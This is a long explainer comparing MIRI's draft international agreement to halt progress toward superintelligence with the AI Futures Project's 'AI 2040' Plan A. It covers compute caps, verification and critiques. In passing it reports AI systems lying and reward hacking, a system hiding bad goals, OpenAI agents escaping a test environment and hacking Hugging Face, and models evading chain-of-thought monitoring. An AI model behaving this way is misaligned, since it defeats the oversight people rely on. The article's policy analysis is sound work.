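# An Internationally Enforced AI Slowdown: The Most Ambitious Tier of AI Safety Plans

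## What is an internationally enforced AI slowdown, and which plans call for it?

An internationally enforced AI slowdown is an agreement in which several states limit how fast, or how far, anyone on their territory may develop the most capable AI systems, and let one another check compliance. In the narrow sense, a slowdown lets AI capabilities keep growing under that limit. A pause stops the growth for a time, and a halt stops it until an agreed condition is met, usually that developers know how to build the next systems safely. Proposals of each type exist, but no such agreement is in force.

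Two proposals are far more detailed than the rest. The earlier one is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose researchers have warned about superintelligent AI for about two decades. It calls for a coalition led by the US and China to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until developers can build ASI safely, which could take decades. The team released the report, with a full draft agreement and commentary, in November 2025 and published it in conference proceedings in July 2026. The team concedes that the political will to sign such an agreement does not yet exist and presents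 the agreement as an end goal.

The other is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026. The AI Futures Project is a US nonprofit best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast that ended in either human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. *AI 2040*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, is also a year-by-year story, but it is meant as a recommendation, "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In the story, the US and Chinese governments make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), published on the day of release, Larsen described the aim as spreading the transition over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

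The AI 2040 scenario is a recommendation written as a story. According to Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's AI-assisted summary of the scenario and its supplements, its authors chose this form because most AI policy proposals fall apart once somebody tries to write down a plausible course of events in which they succeed. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story assumes the United States makes only good choices, while all other countries follow their own incentives and try to thwart America when that benefits them. The story's dates and growth figures follow from its assumptions and are only as credible as those assumptions.

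### Compute, algorithms and misalignment

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models and improve them in two ways. One is to use more compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, or arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Engineers often count chips in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

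The other way is algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and data that get more capability out of the same compute. Scher and colleagues note that this rapidly raises the capability of models trained at any fixed scale. The distinction matters to every plan for a slowdown because inspectors can hope to find and count frontier chips, which are expensive, specialised and gathered in their thousands in large buildings, whereas an algorithm is information that anyone who has it can copy.

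The main motive for slowing down is misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from what its developers intended. Developers train a modern model with an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions to trillions of numerical weights until the model performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can then say with certainty why the model made a particular choice or how it will act in unfamiliar conditions, and nobody can edit the weights by hand to give it a chosen goal. Scher and colleagues note that users can already craft inputs that get round a model's safeguards, and that models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks (reward hacking) despite their developers' efforts to stop it.

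AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain control that humans cannot take back, is a long step from such failures. The systems could then cause human extinction deliberately, for instance to prevent humans from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. The MIRI team believes that developers are not on track to solve the misalignment problem before they build ASI, but says it does not fully defend that belief in the paper. It bases its case for a treaty on the weaker claim that even a one-in-ten chance of extinction would be intolerable. It adds that a government could support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or the misuse of AI to make biological weapons.

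Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now directs the AI Futures Project, takes a similar view of the evidence. In a late July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he discussed how OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment earlier that month and hacked a separate company, Hugging Face. He argued that researchers had already seen the components of such behaviour, but that this incident combined them in one real event. He expects systems with longer-term goals to fail more ambitiously.

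### Why an intelligence explosion would leave governments little time

These plans respond to the fear of an intelligence explosion, and would be less urgent if AI kept improving at its present pace. In such an explosion, AI systems first take over the coding in AI research, then the research itself. Better systems then do better research, which produces still better systems. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

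The AI Futures Project has put numbers on the loop for a world with no slowdown. In Hamamoto's summary, the speed of AI software research relative to today rises as follows:

| Date in the scenario | Milestone | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2030 | AI automates coding | 5x |
| Mid 2030 | Superhuman AI researcher | 25x |
| Late 2030 | AI better than top experts | 250x |
| Late 2030 | Superintelligent AI researcher | 2,000x |
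| Early 2031 | Artificial superintelligence | 10,000x |

At 250 times today's speed, a year's worth of present-day progress takes about a day and a half. These multipliers are modelled guesses about a process that nobody has observed, and a sceptic would most doubt the step from the first to the last. But the argument for a slowdown holds even if the multipliers are much smaller. A legislature that needs a year or two to pass a law is too slow for a two-year takeoff as well as a twelve-month one, and Alexander doubts that even a nimble and competent government could respond in that time.

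Kokotajlo thinks extra AI labour would not necessarily close the gap. A capable system with bad goals might recognise them and hide them for as long as that was useful, so developers cannot rely on releasing it and fixing failures as they appear, as they do with ordinary software. He also expects AI designs to change several times between today's models and superintelligence, and thinks developers may need to stop and restart more than once. He doubts that a decade would be enough for human researchers alone, but finds a few years plausible with a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed. This is why the scenario slows AI down rather than simply stopping it.

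He lists loss of control as the first danger, followed by concentration of power in a few companies or leaders, war between great powers, the loss of nearly all jobs, and misuse by terrorists or criminals. A fast takeoff would make most of these dangers worse. For example, a state that sees its rival a few months from superintelligence has reason to strike while it still can.

### Grading plans by political will

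The time available for safety work depends on who agrees to slow down. A company that stops to examine its models loses ground to its competitors, and a government that makes all its companies stop loses ground to other countries. Scher and colleagues write that companies, to the extent that they worry about catastrophe, face a collective action problem. People who write safety plans therefore now sort them by how much political cooperation each one assumes.

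*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, October 2025) sets out one such ranking. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company works with little compute and little support from its employer. Plan E has even less will behind it.

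Greenblatt also co-wrote the 2040 scenario with five others. It uses the letters somewhat differently, to label the options of a US president who takes office after the 2028 election. The table gives the definitions as Kokotajlo explained them on the podcast, with some detail from Hamamoto. The last column gives Lifland's median estimates of the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of a takeover.

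| Plan | What the United States does | Estimated takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| D, "Race to ASI" | Leaves companies to race through the intelligence explosion at nearly full speed | About 1 year |
| C, "Burn the Lead" | Adds guardrails, but only as many as still let it beat China | 1.1 to 1.5 years |
| B, "Fight China" | Slows down as in C and sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead | 2 to 3 years |
| A, "Verified Slowdown" | Agrees with China, and later most other states, to develop AI slowly and openly under mutual inspection | About 6 years |
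| S, "Shut it all down" | Joins a worldwide halt to frontier development, for at least a few years and with no fixed end | None given |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. The order of the rows matters more, and it follows fairly directly from the definitions, since each step up to Plan A removes or weakens a competitor.

Plans A and S form the top tier. They bind several states for years and let each party verify what the others are doing. A government or company that slows down alone can only use up its existing lead. The MIRI team estimates that a pause in the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would gain perhaps a couple of years. Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies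 would slow Chinese ones too, which implies that the six-month estimate may be too low.

Verification separates the tiers in the story. In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, the United States and China negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States will not let China check American compliance. The president in those scenarios may want a deal as much as the president in Plan A, but will not accept foreign inspectors in American data centres.

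Political will, however, does not rank the top two plans against each other. Plan S gives up more of AI's benefits than Plan A, but Kokotajlo expects large parts of the public to demand Plan S because many people already dislike AI. According to Hamamoto, the scenario's authors are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might even be better, but they prefer Plan A chiefly because they expect a total shutdown to collapse. The MIRI agreement belongs with Plan S. It would halt the advance towards superintelligence while leaving existing AI applications available. The AI Futures team itself gives Plan A a low chance of being tried and considers Plan D the most likely course.

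Both proposals had predecessors. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap, a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computing power. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. A draft treaty against developing superintelligence accompanies the book. Late in 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it.

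### The premise that time is short

How urgent these plans are depends on when AI research will be fully automated. In July 2026, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date, and Hamamoto reports that he repeated roughly even odds for that date before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Earlier that year, the AI Futures Project had moved up his median for a lesser milestone, the full automation of coding, which had been late 2029. The scenario uses 2030 as its default year for automated AI research because Larsen thought that date about as likely as not when the work began. When the group finished *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was 2028, while the other authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

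Kokotajlo relies on two trends. The first is the length of the coding tasks that AI agents can complete on their own, which METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures by the time a skilled human would need. That length has grown exponentially for years and now seems to be growing faster still, though METR's tests have become too easy to measure the newest models clearly. The second trend is revenue. AI that automated the whole economy might earn something like $40 trillion a year, and its makers would presumably reach human-level AI at a much smaller figure, because deployment takes time. Kokotajlo does not expect Anthropic's recent growth to continue, but revenue that merely tripled every year, as OpenAI's has, would reach that range in the early 2030s. This argument is loose, because revenue reflects what customers will pay for today's systems and is a poor guide to whether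 the remaining technical problems can be solved.

Other forecasters expect human-level AI much later, and some researchers doubt that superintelligence is the right thing to plan for at all. The technical objection Kokotajlo takes most seriously is that AI systems need far more examples than people do to learn new tasks. He replies that companies can generate examples of AI research in bulk, by recording their employees and by letting large numbers of agents try things and see what improves the models. This reply is somewhat convincing for AI research, but less so for work in which results are slow or hard to score. His team's forecasting record is mixed and favours neither side. In August 2026, the team estimated that events were moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the speed that *AI 2027* predicted.

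If the later dates are right, a strict deal in the next few years would give up benefits and disrupt an industry to prevent something that was not about to happen. Alexander concedes that if the 2040s bring only a few useful inventions, he is wrong about everything. Scher and colleagues answer that uncertainty is a reason to prepare early, because the longer governments wait, the more the chips needed for dangerous AI will spread and the harder they will be to monitor.

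## What would be restricted, and what would stay allowed?

Both proposals leave existing AI models in use and restrict the development of more capable ones. The MIRI agreement limits the computing power used to train a model, which an engineer can estimate before training begins. Plan A limits what the finished model can do, and the United States and China raise that limit together over several years. The MIRI agreement therefore aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, while Plan A deliberately goes past that point at a controlled speed.

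### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues would limit training runs according to their total FLOP. No party to the agreement may carry out a run above 10²⁴ FLOP or let anyone on its territory do so. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP needs advance permission, and anyone may carry out a smaller run without permission. The rules cover every process that adjusts a model's weights, so calling a run fine-tuning (the further training of a finished model on new examples) would not exempt it.

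The upper limit is slightly below the training compute of near-frontier models in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The team set the limit low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model, and because algorithms keep improving. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, which required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The AI agreement, by contrast, would not require anyone to delete existing models that exceed the limit.

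For a run that needs permission, the developer first gives the agreement's technical body the training code, supervised access to the training data and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site, and the run can start only when both sides have approved it in writing. The inspectors check that the code uses only training techniques on an approved list. The technical body may ask for copies of the model during training and may halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

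The agreement sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate it and were trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 such models. Many have open weights, meaning that anyone can download and run them, so no government could take them back. Without the limit, a developer could make a strong existing model much stronger with a training run that would be legal for a new one.

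Limits on training are of little use if nobody knows where the chips are. Any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared and opened to monitoring, and governments have 120 days to arrange this. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or are in machines connected at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than ordinary home internet. Three standard eight-chip H100 servers in one building exceed this threshold. Large data centres can stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

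The team chose 16 partly because of how long it would take to break the rules with such a cluster. Running continuously at half its theoretical speed, it would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Someone with undeclared chips could therefore reach the range that requires a permit, but reaching the banned range would be impractical. The threshold is also high enough to spare hobbyists, very few of whom own that many AI chips.

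All these figures are provisional. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same figures and describes them as best guesses that need further study. It adds that 16 H100-equivalents is twice the size the book treats as clearly safe, though probably still safe for some time. Scher and colleagues accept that the threshold might have to be lowered to eight.

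The agreement also restricts research. MIRI's *Summary*, a short guide to the agreement, lists the subjects:

- training methods that would greatly raise the abilities of general-purpose models, or greatly cut the compute needed to build them
- ways of training one model across many scattered computers
- faster or more efficient AI chips, and methods of manufacturing them

States would ban some of this work and allow the rest under review. The restrictions cover distributed training mainly to protect the chip rules, which would be much less effective if a hundred small clusters could do the work of one large one.

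Most of today's uses of AI would stay legal. Companies could keep running their existing models and selling access to them. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation could continue, and the technical body could let a self-driving or medical project exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. Writing better prompts is not on the list of restricted methods because it does not change a model's weights.

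This lenient treatment of existing models becomes riskier the later the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a model can do catastrophic harm simply by running, or can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures than the draft agreement contains. The US government has already faced a mild version of this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, it temporarily banned Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, over fears that hackers and terrorists would use it, and let it return only after Anthropic promised extra safeguards. A treaty that froze training in 2026 would leave models of that strength in use.

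### Plan A

Under Plan A, the United States and China first declare all their computing power and move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that the other side can inspect. New training then stops worldwide for a time. Data centres keep answering users' requests with existing models, and inspectors only have to confirm that nobody is training, which is simpler than judging what a particular training run is for. While it lasts, this stop is stricter than the MIRI agreement, which allows small training runs freely and medium ones with a permit.

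Training starts again in the early 2030s, after long negotiations. Astral Codex Ten explains that existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek still train and sell models, but only in monitored data centres and under a ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. According to 80,000 Hours, companies must also publish the architectures, training methods and alignment techniques used in frontier training centres, while data centres that serve customers stay private.

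A general ceiling cannot settle every case. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a Chinese company gets promising early results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let a model keep learning from small amounts of data while it works. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want a ban because safety tests examine a model before release, and a model that keeps learning could pick up abilities that nobody has tested. The dispute reaches the US president and Xi Jinping, who threaten and yell at each other before agreeing that both countries will ban the technique. Under Plan A, the list of forbidden methods grows out of public argument and bargaining, whereas the MIRI agreement starts from a whitelist and puts the burden on whoever wants to try something new.

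Plan A also ends the training of new open-weight models from about 2030, because anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. Nobody would search for copies of old models. Astral Codex Ten calls the ban a real loss of freedom but doubts that companies would still give models away in 2030 if each one cost $10 billion to train. When a critic objected to the ban, one of the scenario's authors replied that Plan A would still work without it.

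The same exchange covered privacy. The AI Futures Project's plan would let companies serve some consumers with zero data retention, meaning they keep no record of what the customer typed. The critic pointed out that the plan caps this service at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, with another 100 million under a weaker, probabilistic guarantee and as many as 100 billion with no guarantee. The author answered that a much larger share could be private without harming the plan. The caps therefore seem negotiable, but the author said this only in a comment, and the scenario itself keeps them.

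In the mid-2030s, the capability ceiling stops rising at what Kokotajlo calls "top-expert-dominating AI", AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task (interview notes by Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). AI 2040 forecasts that in an unrestrained race, only about two months would separate this level from superintelligence, so the pause begins just before the period the plan is most meant to avoid. During the pause, companies keep running enormous numbers of these models, and much of the models' work is alignment research.

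Models this capable could do most jobs, and economies that used them freely might grow fast enough to start another arms race. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, if the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese by 100 per cent, the American economy would be nine times larger than the Chinese after a decade. AI 2040 therefore confines AI-run industry to special economic zones under inspection. It also limits growth in the production of robots and computing power to a factor of four each year, and requires producers to hold permits. In the story, the American cap for 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and demand is so strong that a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. According to Buteau's personal blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay citizens a dividend from the proceeds.

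Accounts of Plan A differ on the growth cap. Rodriguez and Cox report a cap of one doubling of compute a year, while the other version allows quadrupling. Over five years, doubling would multiply the stock of chips by 32 and quadrupling by about a thousand, so the two versions would lead to very different worlds by the mid-2030s. Even a yearly doubling is fast compared with growth in ordinary industries. The cap would keep the two powers level but would do little to make chips scarce.

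### A worked example

The FLOP of a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by the operations each chip performs per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the number of seconds. Take a company that trains a new model on 1,000 H100 chips for 30 days. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in the coarser 8-bit format, which Scher and colleagues assume in their own sums. They also assume that a run achieves half the theoretical speed. The 30 days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so:

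1,000 × (1.98 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is more than twice the MIRI limit. The company would have to stop on the twelfth day to stay within it. Shorter runs on the same chips fall under different rules, as the table shows.

| Length of run on 1,000 H100s | Total FLOP | MIRI rule for a new model | MIRI rule for further training of a pre-agreement model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 7 × 10²¹ | No permit needed | No permit needed |
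| 1 day | 9 × 10²² | Permit needed | Permit needed |
| 10 days | 9 × 10²³ | Permit needed | Illegal |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Illegal | Illegal |

Even for the two-hour run, the company would have to keep its chips in a declared facility, because 1,000 is far above 16.

Under Plan A, whether the four runs are legal depends on the year. All four are illegal while new training is on hold. Once training resumes, the 30-day run could go ahead in a licensed data centre if the company published its methods and the model stayed below the ceiling. The run would be tiny by then, since the American cap for 2032 is five million times larger than this company's 1,000 chips, and a frontier developer would probably be using far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The FLOP total would be recorded in a public database of training runs, but it would not determine whether the model was legal.

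The two plans compare as follows.

| | MIRI agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Main limit | FLOP used in training | Abilities of the finished model |
| Existing models | Stay in use, with at most 10²³ FLOP of further training | Stay in use |
| New general-purpose models | None above 10²⁴ FLOP; permit needed from 10²² FLOP | None at first, then any model below a rising ceiling |
| Highest level of AI | Below AI that can automate AI research | Roughly the best human experts, in the mid-2030s |
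| Research | Ban or official review for work on stronger training methods and AI chips | Open publication, with bans on single techniques |
| AI chips | Declared sites for clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Licensed data centres for nearly all AI chips |
| New chips and robots | Tracking of all new AI chips | Growth of at most 4x a year, or 2x for compute in Kokotajlo's interview |

### Why a FLOP limit weakens with time

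A FLOP limit is an indirect way to limit capability, and the capability that a given amount of FLOP produces keeps changing. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use FLOP, which inspectors can count.

By their figures, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1, whose training took about four times the legal limit, with a run at the limit about fifteen months after its release. After a little over four years, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no permit, would achieve what takes 10²⁴ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the necessary FLOP by a factor of about seven, or roughly two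 years of average progress. Gains from fine-tuning, or from using more computing power for each answer, could let developers get around the limits with even less warning.

One of the agreement's two defences is to adjust its numerical limits. The technical body would test models in the range that requires permits, partly to find out whether algorithms were improving despite the research ban. If it saw a danger, its director could immediately lower the limits on FLOP or cluster size. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the agreement's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it, and either country could refuse.

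This defence works for only a few years. If the limit on cluster size had to fall as fast as algorithms improved, it would drop from 16 H100-equivalents to one in about two and a half years. Inspectors would lose track of clusters well before that. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, expect serious difficulty below 100, and already regard 16 as challenging.

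The agreement therefore depends mainly on the research ban. If the ban held, the thresholds could stay where they are for a long time, but if it failed, lowering them would gain only a little time and become increasingly intrusive. The team says it dislikes banning research but sees no other way to stop progress when developers can substitute compute and algorithms for each other. It also concedes that the agreement would fail if a new kind of AI needed little computing power.

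Plan A avoids the problem of a fixed number because its ceiling applies even to models that reach it through clever algorithms. The scenario's governments also steer companies towards making progress through larger training runs, which are easier to see and undo, rather than through better algorithms. Published research removes some of the incentive to look for new algorithms, since no company could keep one to itself. Whether this would slow algorithmic progress is disputed.

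A capability ceiling has the opposite weakness. It requires regulators to judge what a model will be able to do before it exists, which Scher and colleagues think nobody can do. Regulators could test each model after training and forbid its release, but by then a model above the ceiling would be sitting in a data centre, where its own developers or a thief might use it. Raising the ceiling in small steps makes a large surprise less likely, but it does not help with a sudden jump like the one the transformer produced.

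### When ordinary computers would need limits

Neither plan would regulate the phones and laptops people own today. According to MIRI, one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a household would need dozens of machines to reach the 16-chip line. Governments would make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, mainly to catch people assembling hidden clusters from loose chips. The 16-chip line would affect organisations such as well-funded university laboratories, whose clusters are about that size.

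Someone could in principle train a large model on many ordinary devices connected over the internet. Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model this way would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, more than any government could enlist in secret. Small chips also work poorly together because they have little memory and lose time passing data to one another. The largest successful run on scattered hardware has reached about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and even that run used dedicated AI chips.

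Plan A would add limits if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. At present growth rates, that would happen in the mid-2030s, or sooner if AI sets off an economic boom. Governments could then sell a fixed number of production permits, which would work like a tax on new devices, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Buyers would not need a licence, and devices with redesigned chips would face no limit.

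That trigger depends on the amount of hardware, which changes more slowly than algorithms do. At the historical rate, the computing power needed for a given capability halves in less than eight months, so after three years the 5 to 10 per cent of the world's devices would shrink to between 0.2 and 0.4 per cent for an equally capable model. This worries Scher and colleagues more than the number of laptops does. They write that if algorithms kept improving at the old pace, ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous and monitoring data centres would no longer be enough. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer machines and think it would be wrong to try. Plan A would address the problem by finishing its work within a decade or two, before a dangerous model fits on academic hardware. Both plans therefore depend on slowing the improvement of algorithms, and a government that waited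 for device production to double could be years too late.

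## Should the brake be on chips, on algorithms or on published research?

Both plans try to slow algorithmic progress, but in opposite ways, and they disagree about chips. The MIRI agreement caps the size of training runs and bans research that would make small runs more powerful. Plan A lets the world's stock of AI chips grow about ten-thousandfold in the 2030s, relies on regulators to hold algorithms back, and requires companies to publish almost everything they learn. Some of the sharpest criticism of Plan A concerns these choices and comes from people who also want a slowdown.

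Because developers can partly substitute chips and algorithms for each other, a treaty that limits only one would let them keep advancing through the other. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that as either improves, more developers can reach a given level of performance, and each developer can achieve more than before.

### Why Plan A keeps building chips

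Plan A favours larger training runs over better algorithms because chips are easier to guard than ideas. A new algorithm would soon reach any covert project (secret development on undeclared chips), and nobody could take it back. When algorithms do improve, regulators favour improvements that a covert project would struggle to copy or use, such as huge libraries of practice tasks for models or methods that work only at very large scale.

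Extra chips also let companies absorb a safety tax, the additional money, compute or time that a safer design requires. The usual example is chain of thought, the intermediate steps that today's reasoning models write out in ordinary language. A person or another AI can read those steps for signs of deception. A model that reasoned in internal numbers, which researchers call neuralese, might get more capability from the same compute, but nobody could read its reasoning. Under Plan A, governments could ban neuralese, and companies could make up for the lost capability with more compute.

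If only one company kept its models' reasoning readable, it would fall behind its competitors. Astral Codex Ten explains that companies that have stopped racing have no reason to hurry towards unreadable reasoning. Readable reasoning is worth the disadvantage only while the written steps reflect what the model is really doing, and bad training can make them misleading. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by an evaluator at METR, notes that several companies have accidentally trained models on their chains of thought, which could teach a model to write whatever its graders like to see.

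One of the scenario's co-authors argues that the length of a slowdown matters less than the safety work and safety taxes that fit into it. On this view, five years with capable models, a large safety tax and a lot of AI help with alignment could reduce the risk of takeover more than ten years with weak models. Research on weak models also might not carry over to later designs. If the world had paused to study AI safety just before the transformer was invented, it would have had to discard most of the results.

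### The dry tinder objection

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Forethought, a nonprofit that researches the transition to advanced AI, compares Plan A to a city that halts a fire outside its gates and then builds large structures out of flammable wood to study it. The dry tinder is the chips and unused algorithms that pile up during a slowdown. The chips help with safety while the deal holds, but if it breaks, countries start racing again with far more compute than they had when they stopped.

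The estimate uses the AI Futures Project's figures. The world's AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030, so by the start of 2033 it is roughly 100 times larger. It grows fivefold again over the next year and then about 1.6-fold a year, so by 2040 it is roughly 100 times larger again. The project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compute has grown tenfold twice by 2033, so the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. By 2040 it has grown tenfold four times, so the explosion would run 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600.

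| Year in which the deal breaks | AI compute relative to 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration, if it would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1x | 1x | 1 year |
| 2033 | About 100x | 25x | About 15 days |
| 2040 | About 10,000x | About 600x | 14 to 15 hours |

The last row extrapolates the fivefold rule a long way, and some steps in AI research, such as waiting for a training run to finish, may not speed up in proportion to the number of chips. But even if the explosion took ten times as long as the 2040 figure, it would last only about six days. Slower chip growth helps more in the early years. Under Kokotajlo's cap of one doubling a year, an explosion would take about twelve weeks in 2033 and about three days in 2040.

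Algorithms accumulate too. Under Plan A, companies may research new methods as long as they publish them, and governments then decide which ones to ban. A country that broke the deal could use all the banned methods at once. During the 2030s, more companies and countries also acquire enough compute and software to start a fast intelligence explosion of their own. A government that suspected a rival of secretly preparing one would be tempted to start its own first.

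How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race already looked. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone loses little if a failed deal makes it a hundred times faster. The loss is much greater for someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and expects a shortage of compute to prevent a software explosion, because Plan A would supply the missing compute. Plan A's proposed safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, under which each side could destroy or disable the other's new data centres, but Forethought doubts that governments would carry it out.

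### Capping chips and letting software advance

Forethought proposes reversing the controls, with governments banning the building of new AI compute and chip factories but letting capabilities rise slowly through better software. Far less compute would accumulate that could fuel a sudden jump in capabilities, so it would be easier to go slowly and to stop again when necessary.

Forethought concedes this has drawbacks. Developers would need to get more out of smaller models, probably with neuralese, so they would give up much of the safety tax. Forethought calls this "a big deal", but argues that somebody has to learn to align neuralese models eventually, and that today's more readable AI could help. Software would also leak to covert projects more easily than chips. Governments could limit the damage with better security, and by favouring algorithms that need enormous scale or run well only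 on the kind of chips legitimate projects use.

Forethought is unsure which approach is safer and suspects the AI Futures Project is unsure too. Forethought would start with software because that choice is easier to reverse. If governments found that they could not trust neuralese models, they could build more chips, though that would take a while. If they had built the chips first and then found that they could not detect cheating fast enough, they would have to demolish data centres and factories, which the owners would fight.

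This argument is incomplete because software progress is also hard to reverse. Forethought is right that politicians would hate to destroy valuable chips, but they could do it, whereas no government can make thousands of researchers forget an algorithm. Advancing software first keeps the option of building chips later but gives up the option of keeping the new algorithms from covert projects.

A staff member at Lightcone, whose team worked on the AI 2040 scenario for months, proposed a variant called Plan A* in the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario. It keeps much of Plan A but leaves out the large build-out of data centres and any direct attempt to stop algorithmic progress. Heavy restrictions on the supply of compute would slow that progress instead, since researchers need chips for their experiments. The proposer thinks that in many cases this alone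 would gain 15 to 30 years.

The estimate depends on how strongly a chip shortage slows research. Another commenter put the share of algorithmic progress that depends on scale or compute at about 90 per cent, without explaining the figure. At the historical threefold yearly rate, ten years of progress would cut the FLOP needed for a given capability by a factor of about 59,000, which is more than the 10,000-fold growth in chips under Plan A. If Plan A stopped algorithmic progress entirely, Plan A* would be slower only if the shortage cut the yearly gain from a factor of three to less than about 2.5.

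The strongest reason to prefer a limit on chips is that regulators may be unable to control algorithms at all. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion imagined an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a new training dataset. Academics think the company's model has become smarter, although the standard tests do not show it. The American regulator has 200 staff and many other complaints to handle, and by the time it makes any progress with its Indian counterpart, European and American companies have copied the method. Months later, there are signs that models trained this way are more inclined to scheme against their users, and the president has to persuade other world leaders to roll the method back. The commenter expects regulation of algorithms to slow progress by a factor of two at most and to favour whoever is most willing to skirt the rules. The scenario is hypothetical,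 but it requires only slow regulators and vague papers, and Plan A would need regulators to avoid both problems for a decade.

The same commenter would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding would take 10 to 20 years, so a broken deal would not lead straight back to a race. Scher and colleagues also think dismantling the supply chain could give other countries a decade or more to intervene. They left existing chips in place to make their agreement more politically acceptable and to let people keep using today's models.

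One of the scenario's authors replied that dismantling might be at least as good as Plan A, but that a secret project with 100,000 chips would then be much more dangerous. Under Plan A, such a project would have only 0.002 per cent of the compute that American companies may own in 2032. In a world without large data centres, the same chips might be the biggest cluster anywhere. Scher and colleagues hold that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. Their approach is better if a covert project could do catastrophic harm by itself, but share matters more if the danger is that the project overtakes everyone else.

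### Total research transparency

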